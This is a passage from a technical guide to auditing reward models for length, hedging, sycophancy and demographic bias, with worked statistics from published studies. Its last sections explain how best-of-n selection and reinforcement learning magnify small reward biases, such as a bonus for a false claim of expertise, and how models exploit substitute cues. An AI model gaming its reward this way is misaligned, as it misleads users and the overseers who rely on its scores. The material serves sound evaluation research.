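3. Subtract the score of the second rewrite from the score of the first.

For a long response, the model shortens first and then lengthens, and the auditor again subtracts the short version's score from the long one's.

One of their examples is a short answer about video games, written without capital letters. ArmoRM scored the original 0.117, the longer rewrite 0.155 and the shortened rewrite 0.147. Comparing the longer rewrite with the original suggests that length added 0.038, but comparing it with the shortened rewrite suggests that length added only 0.007. Most of the 0.038 probably came from tidier writing, which both rewrites share.

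To see why this works, let e₁ and e₂ be the amounts that unintended changes add to the scores of the long and short rewrites:

(long + e₁) − (short + e₂) = (long − short) + (e₁ − e₂)

The last term averages zero if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions and those changes affect the score equally whether or not the cue is present.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. They added typing errors only to reviews that start with a vowel. A simple comparison of average scores then made starting with a vowel look harmful. A single rewrite did too, because GPT-4o corrected the errors when it changed the opening. Both false effects grew as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

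Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several leading reward models. Simple comparisons of long and short responses gave much larger length effects than two rewrites did, and they suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artifact of such comparisons. OffsetBias's improvement over FsfairX on length was also smaller than it first appeared.

The first condition is doubtful for length, however. Lengthening often adds information and shortening often removes it, so the change in information follows the change in length and cannot cancel. In one of their sentiment examples, the original text described what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do, and the negative version changed this to "unable to". ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. The method attributes the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to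 sentiment, although the negative rewrite had also reversed the meaning. Someone therefore still has to read a sample of the pairs. The rewriting itself costs roughly $60 for two rewrites of 25,000 film reviews.

### When longer correct answers lose

An answer key provides a partial check on whether an edit has damaged an answer. *One Bias After Another* uses one in its test on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics questions. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each question 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long. A scorer with no length bias should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the longer version.

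| Reward model | Accuracy, concise version | Accuracy, verbose version | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +1.66 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −0.61 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −0.83 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −1.21 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −0.37 |

The last column gives the effects on the same scale as the earlier DIF tests. By the Educational Testing Service's cutoffs, three are large, Skywork Qwen 0.6B's is moderate and Skywork Llama 8B's is negligible. DeBERTa, the oldest model, chooses no better than chance between concise solutions but strongly favors verbose ones. The four newer models all penalize length. Their developers used training data curated to remove the preference for verbosity, and apparently overcorrected.

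An auditor who tests only for a preference for length would pass all four models, because a one-sided test cannot detect a penalty for verbosity, however large. AllenAI's model would pass even though it prefers a wrong answer to a verbose correct one 44% of the time. Averaging across models is also misleading, because DeBERTa's large gain offsets most of the losses and leaves an average change of only −4.8 points.

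Assuming the wrong sign for a length bias can also lead to the wrong remedy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports that GRM, a small reward model, was about equally accurate whether the better response was the longer one (89.9%) or the shorter one (89.3%). Subtracting a standard length penalty changed these figures to 88.1% and 91.0%, which biased the model against length. A two-sided test, reported separately for each model, avoids both mistakes.

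The size of the penalties in the mathematics test is less certain than their direction. A fairly small language model was told to add explanation and context, and it wrote the verbose solutions in one step. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore reflect mistakes or irrelevant remarks it introduced. These flaws might not have affected DeBERTa's scores, since DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions even before the rewriting. Shortening the verbose solutions again and scoring the result would show how much of the penalty comes from rewriting.

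### Answers that express uncertainty

The same researchers tested expressions of uncertainty with a fixed template, which avoids the problems of free rewriting. One version of each answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the other just stated the answer. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across four benchmarks. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork Qwen 0.6B.

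A direct correct answer is arguably better than a hedged one, so a reward model can legitimately score it higher. *One Bias After Another* sets the expected order in advance, from highest score to lowest: direct correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong, direct wrong. A hedged correct answer should therefore always score higher than a direct wrong one, but on the mathematics questions, Skywork Llama 8B scored it higher only 26.5% of the time.

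### Human preferences as a criterion

Most requests have no answer key. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead used human choices to study length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each cue, they had GPT-4o answer 100 queries, then used two rewrites to create a version with more of the cue and a version with less. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided which version was better. Four reward models and three LLM judges then made the same comparisons.

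Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the version with more of the cue, and miscalibration is the share in which its preference differs from the human majority's. Overall, the scorers' skew was more than 60% and their miscalibration was about 40%.

The human choices play much the same role as the matching criterion in a DIF test. They estimate how much the edit changed quality, so a fair scorer should prefer the biased version as often as people do, which may be far from 50% of the time. The reward models preferred structured versions 89.5% of the time, and people did so about equally often. The models preferred the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, but people chose it 20.9% of the time, a difference of 1.23 logits. For length, the figures were 60.1% and 33.7%, a difference of 1.09 logits. An auditor who took 50% as the standard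 would wrongly call structure the worst bias and jargon almost harmless. As with any human criterion, the comparison would miss an unjustified preference for lists that people and scorers share.

Miscalibration is harder to interpret because it includes random disagreement. If a scorer and a human panel each prefer the sycophantic version in half the pairs, but their choices are unrelated, miscalibration is 50% even though neither favors sycophancy more than the other. The reward models preferred sycophantic versions less often than people did, yet their choices differed from the human majority's in 40.6% of pairs. The LLM judges clearly favored sycophancy, choosing the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

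The human majorities were also unreliable for some cues. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement by giving a unanimous vote 1 and a two-to-one vote 2/3. Three people choosing at random between two versions would average 75%, or slightly less if some of them voted for a tie. Agreement was 85.7% for vagueness but only 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. The overall preference for shorter versions is still informative, because the 33.7% preference rate for longer versions is well below half. But the majority vote on any single length pair is close to random, so comparing overall preference rates is safer than counting disagreements pair by pair.

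### When natural and edited responses disagree

Natural and edited responses can lead to opposite conclusions about the same scorer. *One Bias After Another* includes three kinds of evidence about length. The first two columns below show correlations between score and length in natural responses, first across the varied prompts of the benchmark RewardBench 2 and then among 64 answers to the same mathematics question. The last column shows how accuracy changed with the edited solutions.

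| Reward model | Correlation across prompts | Correlation within a question | Change from editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.30 | +34 points |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.47 | −0.02 | −12 points |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.30 | −0.01 | −14 points |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.37 | 0.03 | −25 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.02 | −8 points |

All five models seem to reward length in the first column, but only DeBERTa does in the second, and the other four penalize it in the third. The first column mixes prompts, and the arbitrary constants in reward scores can differ from prompt to prompt. The correlations in the first two columns don't adjust for quality. The edited solutions are much longer than the originals, so the newer models may ignore ordinary differences in length and penalize extreme ones.

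In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, FsfairX scored responses with exclamation marks higher in only 29% of comparisons with otherwise identical responses without them. On natural pairs from RewardBench, however, it seemed to favor exclamation marks, scoring the better response higher 90.8% of the time when that response had more of them and 71.1% when it had fewer. Probably either natural responses with exclamation marks have something else that FsfairX rewards, or the pairs in which they were better were easier to judge.

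An auditor can learn from such disagreements by measuring the cue's effect in both natural and edited responses, using the same kinds of prompts, the same range of lengths and the same unit. The estimate for natural responses comes from the earlier regression with quality ratings. For the estimate from edited responses, people should compare the quality of the two versions of each response so that the auditor can subtract the effect of any change in quality.

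| Matched natural responses | Edited pairs | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Similar bonus | The scorer rewards length itself | Convert the bonus into units of quality |
| Bonus | No effect | Another feature accompanies length, or rating error creates a false bonus | Add other cues to the regression and collect second ratings |
| No effect | Bonus | Rewriting improved the text, or long natural responses have a feature the scorer penalizes | Rewrite twice and read the pairs |
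| No effect | Penalty | The scorer penalizes only padding or extreme length | Try several smaller edits |
| Bonus | Penalty | A strong accompanying feature hides the penalty, or the edits are unlike natural text | Do both of the previous checks |

A third set of texts can help separate these explanations. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) train a model on natural differences in length together with lengthening and shortening rewrites, and use a separate term to capture changes that all the rewrites share. An auditor can more simply add neutral rewrites, which reword a response without changing its length. If these raise the score by 0.2 on average, a 0.2 gain from a single lengthening rewrite is not evidence of length bias.

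Before interpreting a disagreement between the estimates from natural responses and edited pairs, the auditor should check that it is larger than chance would produce. In a hypothetical audit, natural responses give a length bonus of 0.30 per 100 words (standard error 0.05), and edited pairs give 0.10 (standard error 0.04). If the estimates come from separate prompts, the difference of 0.20 has a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.04²) = 0.064, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If they share prompts, the auditor can estimate the standard error of the difference by resampling the prompts and recalculating both estimates each time.

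The auditor next checks whether rating error explains the gap between the two estimates. Suppose responses that are 100 words longer are half a point better on average, the ratings have a reliability of 0.7, and each point of quality raises the score by 1.2. The earlier formula then gives a false bonus of 1.2 × (1 − 0.7) × 0.5 = 0.18. Subtracting it reduces the natural estimate from 0.30 to 0.12, close to the 0.10 from edited pairs. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.95, the false bonus would be only 0.03, and the auditor would have to look for another feature that long responses share.

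## Testing for demographic bias

A scorer can treat a social group unfairly in three ways. It may favor text written by one group over equally good text by another, it may favor text about one group, or it may score the same response differently depending on the user's group. A reward model can pass a test for one of these biases and fail a test for another, so the test has to be designed for the kind of bias being studied.

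| Question | Example | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Text by a group | Do answers by second-language writers score too low? | Match texts on quality and test for differential item functioning (DIF) |
| Text about a group | Does an answer about an engineer score higher with "he" than with "she"? | Edited pairs that change only the group mentioned |
| A response to a user from a group | Does the same budgeting advice score lower when the user is a woman? | Keep the response fixed and change the prompt |

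The first question requires matching, because nobody can edit an essay into the one a different person would have written. For the second, an auditor can swap "she" for "he" as long as the sentence stays true and natural. The third allows the cleanest test, because the response doesn't change, but the test only makes sense when the user's group shouldn't affect the answer. That condition holds for instructions on boiling rice but may not hold for advice on cancer screening.

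### Speech and essay scorers

Automated exam scoring is the closest precedent for auditing a reward model. Automated scorers learn from human ratings, much as reward models learn from human choices, and exam records often include the examinee's gender and native language.

In *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022) ran a DIF test on a scorer built from BERT, an early language model. The scorer gave 0, 1 or 2 points to each of 9,505 transcribed spoken answers to one question on an English test for American pupils in grades 2 and 3. They used a Wald test to compare the question's difficulty and discrimination for boys and girls of equal proficiency. They made the same comparison between Spanish speakers and speakers of six other home languages.

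None of the 14 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, and the human scores showed no significant DIF either. But five of the 14 p-values were below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one, though the language comparisons aren't independent because they share a reference group. The smallest p-value, for the question's difficulty for Vietnamese speakers, was 0.0025. It missed the cutoff of 0.0018 but would have met the 0.0036 cutoff for the usual 5% false discovery rate. The question was also short and easy, with 77% of answers earning full marks, which left little room for bias to appear. Kwako and colleagues decline to draw a general conclusion from one question.

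A later, larger study, *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment* (Kwako, 2023), analyzed 15,000 pupils with ten native languages, who each answered three speaking questions. It matched pupils on their performance in listening, reading and writing, so that any bias in the speaking scores would not affect the matching. It sorted pupils into ten proficiency levels, compared each language group with Spanish speakers at the same level, and expressed the differences in standard deviations.

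In grades 9 to 12, the human ratings of the other nine language groups differed from those of equally proficient Spanish speakers by an average of 0.196 standard deviations, ignoring direction. Kwako classes this as moderate DIF. For BERT's scores, the average difference was 0.025 higher (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.039). Most of the DIF in the automated scores was therefore already present in the human ratings that BERT learned from. BERT did not significantly increase DIF by gender.

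Even that small increase may not mean that BERT treated the groups less equally. The measure divides each difference by the standard deviation of the scores, and models that predict human ratings often produce less varied scores than people do. If the standard deviation of BERT's scores was 11% smaller, that would explain the whole increase even if the differences in points were the same.

Some of the 0.196 DIF in the human scores could also reflect real differences in speaking, because pupils matched on reading, writing and listening may not speak equally well. This matters less for the comparison between BERT and the human raters, because both scored the same pupils, matched in the same way.

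Kwako also found that bias in one part of a system doesn't always bias the score. Amazon's transcription software made more errors with older Vietnamese-speaking pupils than with other pupils, but this did not bias the speaking scores.

Many essay datasets have no separate test score to match students on, so Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, matched them on the human essay score. They trained XLNet, a language model that can read long texts, to score persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, and tested it on 10,356 essays. Among students with the same human score, XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys, and Black students 0.07 lower than white students. The human scores had gaps in the same directions, so Kwako and Ormerod conclude that XLNet magnified them.

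Random error in the human scores would produce the same pattern even if XLNet measured quality perfectly. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.8 and one group's essays are really 0.3 standard deviations better, the earlier formula gives a false gap of (1 − 0.8) × 0.3 = 0.06. Kwako and Ormerod limit their claims to bias relative to the human scores. They note that no public essay dataset had the unbiased test questions that a full DIF analysis would need.

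### Why average gaps mislead

A common check on an automated scorer is the standardized mean difference, which is the average machine score minus the average human score, divided by the standard deviation. Kwako and Ormerod give 0.15 as a commonly accepted limit for all essays together. An auditor can also calculate the difference for each demographic group, but a result of zero does not prove fairness, because the measure compares group averages instead of equally good essays. Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, study the detection of bias with psychometric methods and simulations.

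Machine scores tend to be closer to the overall average than human scores are, because a model trained to minimize its errors makes cautious predictions when it can't fully judge quality. Suppose a machine gives every essay a score of 0.8θ, where θ is its true quality and the overall average is 0. Two equally good essays always get the same score, so there is no DIF. But if group A's essays average 0.4 and group B's average −0.4, the raw differences are not zero:

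| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score, without bias | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Average machine score | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| Machine minus human | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Machine minus human, if the machine also takes 0.08 off every essay by group B | −0.08 | 0 |

In the third row, a fair machine looks biased against group A. In the last row, the machine is biased against group B, but group B's raw difference is zero. A regression of the machine score on quality and group would correctly estimate the bias as 0 in the first case and −0.08 in the second, if the quality measure had little error.

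The simpler gap between two groups' average machine scores is even less informative, because it also includes impact, the real difference in quality.

### Finding the feature responsible

When a scorer shows DIF between groups, the next step is to find out which features of the text cause it. Differential feature functioning applies the logic of DIF to a single feature, such as essay length or the rate of grammatical errors. It checks whether groups differ on that feature when their essays are equally good. Zhang, Dorans and colleagues (2017), in *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring*, applied this idea to e-rater, the Educational Testing Service's essay scorer, and gender was one of the subjects they studied.

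Suppose that, among essays with the same human rating, girls write 50 more words than boys, and that the scorer adds 0.2 points for every 100 extra words at equal quality. Length then gives girls an advantage of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 points. If the total gender DIF is 0.12 points, length explains most of it. Whether this advantage is unfair depends on whether the extra words deserve credit.

A feature causes DIF only if the groups differ on it and the scorer rewards it. If girls and boys wrote equally long essays at the same level of quality, a length bonus of any size would cause no gender DIF.

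Older essay scorers combine a known list of features, but learned scorers have no such list. An auditor can still measure length, formatting, spelling and tone separately and test each one. Kwako and Ormerod instead checked whether the internal features that XLNet used for scoring also predicted a student's group. The predictions were weak for nearly all prompts, with one exception where the features identified English language learners well (kappa of 0.75). A scorer may contain information about a group without using it in the score, so this test can suggest where to look for bias but can't establish that it exists.

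### Reward models and who wrote the text

There is little evidence on how reward models score text by different demographic groups. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* that Mire and colleagues (2025) found that reward models penalize African American Language.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, which found significant group differences in all eight reward models it tested, also compares scores by who wrote the text. It groups authors by academic discipline, such as physics or economics, rather than by race or gender. The reward models scored 2,000 published abstracts from each discipline as responses to prompts asking for an abstract for a given title. The study doesn't match the abstracts on quality or hold the text fixed. The prompts also differ, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores doesn't cancel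 when the groups are compared.

The study also reports that the two models with the highest benchmark scores were the fairest. It measures unfairness as the largest gap between two disciplines' average scores, divided by the model's overall average. This was 12% for Nemotron-4-340B and 263% for a Tulu model. Dividing by the average makes little sense when the scores have an arbitrary zero point. If two disciplines average 1.0 and 1.5, the measure is 0.5/1.25 = 40%. Adding 10 points to every score leaves the model's preferences unchanged but reduces the measure to about 4%. Nemotron had the second-largest group differences of the eight models by the study's other statistic, which compares variation between disciplines with variation within them.

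Kumar and colleagues kept the response the same and added a short statement of identity at the beginning, such as "I am a woman." They trained reward models on several sets of human preferences, including one based on Reddit answers, where upvotes show which answer people preferred. The test resembles one for authorship, although a stated identity is not the same as text that someone from that group would naturally write.

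One reward model, built on Llama 2 7B, was trained on data from a legal advice forum. Given the same answer with different prefixes, it scored the version with "I am a woman" higher than the one with "I am a man" 90% of the time, and the version with "I am black" higher than the one with "I am white" 79% of the time. It also scored the answer with "I am a woman" higher than the answer with no prefix 99% of the time.

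Such win rates don't show whether the prefix can outweigh a real difference in quality. Kumar and colleagues therefore added one prefix to the better answer and another to the worse one:

| Prefix on the better answer | Prefix on the worse answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79% |
| Woman | Man | 85% |
| Man | Woman | 70% |
| Black | White | 86% |
| White | Black | 69% |

The advantage of "woman" over "man" is about half the difference in log odds between the second and third rows, or 0.44 logits. The advantage of "black" over "white" is about 0.52 logits. These effects are considerable, but far smaller than the win rates on identical answers suggest.

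The reward models in this study also read both answers together, whereas a standard reward model scores each one separately. This may have made the prefixes stand out more.

The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on the Reddit datasets generally scored text higher with the prefixes "woman" and "black". Models trained on Anthropic's dataset of machine-written responses scored text higher with no prefix than with either gender prefix, and higher with "white" than with "black". The base models' preferences differed at first, but training on the same kind of data made them more alike. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the preference data, although Christian and colleagues' experiment with one-word answers showed that reward models can also keep preferences from their base models.

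Kumar and colleagues added randomly chosen prefixes to the training examples without changing which answer was preferred, so the prefixes no longer predicted the choice. This greatly reduced the prefixes' effect on accuracy, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary answers.

### Text about a group

Several studies test reward models with benchmarks originally designed to find stereotypes in language models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tests seven open-source reward models on BBQ, a set of questions about characters from different social groups. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The possible answers are "the Muslim", "the Christian" and "unknown". With no further information, "unknown" is correct. Another version adds that the Christian confessed, so "the Christian" is correct.

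The reward models Beaver and DeBERTa tended to score the stereotyped answer highest, while two Pythia models tended to score "unknown" highest. Beaver never gave "unknown" the top score. Every model did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women and Hispanic people.

These results are clearer evidence of errors than of bias. A scorer that never chooses "unknown" fails every ambiguous question, even if it picks the stereotyped and the unstereotyped person equally often. Questions about disability may also just be harder. A better test for bias would use only the ambiguous questions and compare the scores given to the two answers that name a person. Both answers are equally wrong, so a fair scorer should prefer each about half the time.

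StereoSet, another test, keeps the group the same and changes what the text says about it. One of its items introduces an Arab man and offers one continuation in which he is a pacifist and another in which he is probably a terrorist. Elle found that UltraRM consistently scored stereotyped continuations higher, but most of the other models scored the stereotype higher about as often as the anti-stereotype.

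The two continuations in StereoSet differ in more than their relation to a stereotype. One may be more fluent or more pleasant, or describe something more common, so the test neither holds the text fixed nor matches it on quality. An auditor can fix this by using each continuation with two groups. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four versions of a sentence:

| | "is caring" | "is ambitious" | Difference |
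|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| The man | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The 0.4 in the first row overstates the stereotype effect, because the model also scores "caring" 0.1 higher when the sentence is about a man, where it is not the stereotype. The difference between the rows, 0.3, measures how much the preference for "caring" depends on gender. Subtracting one row from the other cancels any general preference for one adjective or one gender.

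The WinoGender sentences mentioned earlier differ only in a pronoun, so they come closer to ideal edited pairs. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* used them to compare five reward models. Skywork-8B scored the female version higher than the male one in only 27% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B did in 65%. ArmoRM showed no clear preference on WinoGender but had the strongest preference of the five for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. A model may have no general preference for "he" or "she" and still associate women with some traits and men with others, so passing one test is no evidence of passing the other.

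The format of the test also affects the results. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence changed between 9% and 32% of WinoGender choices, depending on the model. Skywork-8B's preference for the female version rose from 27% to 39%. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with the kind of prompt the reward model will receive in use.

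Sachdeva and Boudol's audit of hate-speech ratings also concerned text about groups, but it relied on matching.

### The same response for different users

The cleanest design scores the same response under two prompts that differ only in a person's demographic group. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) used it in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* to test an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2. They wrote pairs of prompts in which a person was either Black or white, or either female or male, and used the pairs where this should not affect the answer. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored every response under both versions of the prompt. They excluded responses with words such as "she" that would have to change between the versions.

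| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage under the white or male prompt | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Share of comparisons in which that prompt gave the higher score | 69% | 74% |
| Advantage for responses written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Advantage for responses written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

The reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. Demir and colleagues use the last two rows to separate this effect into two parts. The average of the rows, about 0.24 for both race and gender, is a constant advantage for the white or male prompt. Half the difference between the rows is a bonus a response receives under the prompt it was written for. This bonus is (0.331 − 0.153)/2 = 0.09 for race and (0.379 − 0.088)/2 = 0.15 for gender.

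Like any constant for a prompt, this one cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. It matters mainly if a developer uses a fixed cutoff, because fewer responses to Black or female users would pass. The bonus is smaller but doesn't cancel. Suppose two responses, one written for a woman and one for a man, have equal average scores over the two prompts. Each response will lead by 0.15 under the prompt of the user it was written for. The reward model therefore favors different answers for the two users, even though the right answer doesn't depend on gender.

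A lead of 0.15 corresponds to a 54% chance of winning, so the effect on a single comparison is small. The test may understate the bonus, because it excluded the responses that referred most openly to gender or race. The model that wrote the responses had also been fine-tuned on examples that never mentioned people, which made it less likely to tailor its answers. But the result depends on which prompts count as neutral. An LLM classified the prompts using a policy that domain experts helped develop, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that some of the classifications are contestable.

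The studies of learned scorers differ widely in how they control for quality:

| Study | Question | Control for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Kwako and colleagues | Text by a group | Matches on proficiency |
| Kwako | Text by a group | Matches on listening, reading and writing |
| Kwako and Ormerod | Text by a group | Matches on the human score |
| *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* | Text by a group | Neither matches nor holds the response fixed |
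| Kumar and colleagues | Text by a group, through a stated identity | Holds the response fixed, apart from the prefix |
| Elle | Text about a group | Neither, though BBQ has an answer key |
| *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* | Text about a group | Holds the text fixed apart from the pronoun in WinoGender, but does neither in StereoSet |
| Demir and colleagues | A response to a user from a group | Holds the response fixed |

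None of the reward-model studies matches responses on quality, so whether reward models undervalue good text by particular groups remains largely untested.

### When opposite biases cancel

An average over several kinds of bias can hide all of them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* found a clear case in Skywork-8B's choices between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations in StereoSet:

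| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log odds of choosing the anti-stereotype | Share choosing the anti-stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The overall figure is almost exactly what an unbiased model would produce, but the model prefers gender and occupational stereotypes and avoids racial ones. The result for religion is less certain because there are only 78 pairs. All five reward models preferred gender stereotypes, and four avoided racial ones.

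The overall figure also depends on how many pairs of each type the test contains. StereoSet has 976 pairs about race and 242 about gender. If those counts were swapped, a model with the same preferences would have an overall share of 42% and look biased.

Biases can also cancel out in exams. If ten questions favor boys and ten others favor girls by the same amount, each question shows DIF, but the total score may be unbiased. Psychometricians therefore distinguish DIF in single questions from differential test functioning, which is bias in the total score. An exam board may accept some DIF that cancels out, because every pupil answers all the questions and the decision depends on the total score.

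A reward model's lack of bias on some prompts doesn't make up for its bias on others. Each response is compared only with other responses to the same prompt, and no total score combines a prompt about nurses with one about religion. If the model rewards a gender stereotype in career advice, avoiding a racial stereotype elsewhere doesn't help the person who asked about careers. An auditor should therefore report each type of bias separately and weight any average by how often users send the corresponding prompts.

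Kwako averaged the absolute values of the DIF estimates across language groups so that an advantage for one group could not hide a disadvantage for another. For example, Marshallese and Mayan speakers in grades 2 and 3 scored lower than equally proficient Spanish speakers. But random errors don't cancel in this average either. If nine groups had no true DIF and each estimate had a standard error of 0.05, the average absolute value would still be about 0.04.

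A better check is a chi-square test of whether all four categories have the same log odds. For the Skywork-8B results above, the statistic is about 60, far above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. The auditor can then report the four signed estimates with their confidence intervals.

A preference for anti-stereotypes is not always a sign of fairness either. StereoSet also includes continuations unrelated to the context. InternLM2-7B, which avoided racial and religious stereotypes more than the other four models, preferred these continuations to relevant but stereotyped ones 56% of the time. When the prompt included an explicit instruction to continue the text, that rate fell to 13%, and the model's overall preference for anti-stereotypes disappeared. Its apparent fairness therefore depended on a prompt format in which context had little effect on its scores.

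### Benchmark rank and stereotypes

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* compared scores on RewardBench with stereotype avoidance in 24 models. Models with higher scores tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race and religion (rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.52) but worse at avoiding those about gender (−0.37). The correlation for all types of stereotype together was 0.14, an average that again obscures opposite results.

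The negative correlation for gender is weak evidence that better models are more sexist. Its p-value was 0.07, and 11 of the 24 models were language models trained directly on preferences rather than dedicated reward models. The researchers calculated an implied reward from each of these 11, which showed little preference for or against gender stereotypes. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, those of every rank tended to prefer the stereotype, so the correlation was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero.

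The correlation for race is stronger among the dedicated reward models, at 0.73, but it seems to reflect the developers' choice of base model. In the full set of 24, models from some base-model families both scored higher on RewardBench and avoided racial stereotypes more. Within a family, the correlation was −0.06, so a developer choosing between two reward models from the same family would learn almost nothing about racial stereotypes from their RewardBench scores.

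## Testing whether the result holds after optimization

An exam board can audit a marker on last year's essays and expect next year's to be similar. But optimizing against a reward model changes the responses it will have to score. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both favor high-scoring responses, so the responses users see become less like those in the audit set (the fixed collection of prompts and responses on which the auditor measured bias). A bias that was small in the audit set can become large, and a correction that worked there can fail.

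### How selection magnifies a small bias

Suppose 2% of a language model's responses open with a false claim of expertise, and a reward model gives these responses 3 extra points. Apart from this bonus, scores range from 0 to 2 according to quality. Averaged over all responses, the claim adds only 0.06 points. But a response with the claim always outscores a response without it, so best-of-n picks one whenever any candidate has it. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

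| Number of candidates | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the selected response has the false claim | 2% | 8% | 28% | 73% |

Reinforcement learning can also magnify the effect of a bonus that is small for every response. In the earlier formula for the optimal language model, a bonus of b multiplies the odds that a response contains the cue by e^(b/β), provided that responses with and without the cue otherwise have the same distribution of scores. If half of the starting model's responses are long, the length bonus is 0.41 and β is 0.1, training would raise the odds of a long response from 1 to e^4.1, or about 60, which means 98% of responses would be long.

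### Linear reliance

Removing one bias may not help if optimization then exploits another. *Reward Bias Substitution* studies this problem and measures a reward model's dependence on cues by its linear reliance:

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr]

Φ is a list of measured cues (such as length and stated confidence), r is the reward score, and E is an average over the audit set. The result is the set of coefficients from an ordinary linear regression of the score on all the cues at once, without a constant term.

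Linear reliance is similar to the coefficient γ in the earlier regression test for differential item functioning (DIF), but that regression also includes a quality rating and a constant for each prompt. Linear reliance normally includes neither, so if longer responses tend to be better, it counts some of the effect of quality as reliance on length. In the earlier example, leaving out quality tripled the estimated length effect. The two measures agree if the auditor adds quality to the list of cues and subtracts each prompt's average from every variable.

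The simplest correction subtracts the estimated length effect from every score:

corrected score = r − g_length × length

The correction makes the reliance on length exactly zero on the same audit set and leaves the reliance on every other cue unchanged. Both results are true by construction, so repeating the length test there provides no evidence that the correction worked. The same regression can give a different coefficient on a trained model's responses.

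### Why audit-set scores cannot certify a correction

To judge a correction, the researchers compare two language models, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They classify the result by the change in true quality and by whether any untargeted spurious cue (one with no bearing on quality) changed:

| Change in true quality | Other spurious cues stay the same | Another spurious cue changes |
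|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score computed on the audit set can always distinguish between successful correction, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the set.

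The proof uses one reward model, one audit set and one correction, but four starting models. The reward model adds up three standardized properties, which we can call length, confidence and quality. They are uncorrelated in the audit set, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the starting models' own responses, however, length is correlated with the other two properties to different degrees. When β is 1, removing the length bonus changes average confidence by minus its correlation with length, and average quality likewise:

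| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every audit-set statistic is the same in all four cases, because only the starting model differs.

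The label "substitution" is a little misleading here because it covers any change in another spurious cue, including one a developer might welcome, such as the fall in confidence in the third case. If the correlation were −0.5 instead of 0.5, confidence would rise and the audit set would still look the same. An auditor should therefore report the direction of each change as well as the label.

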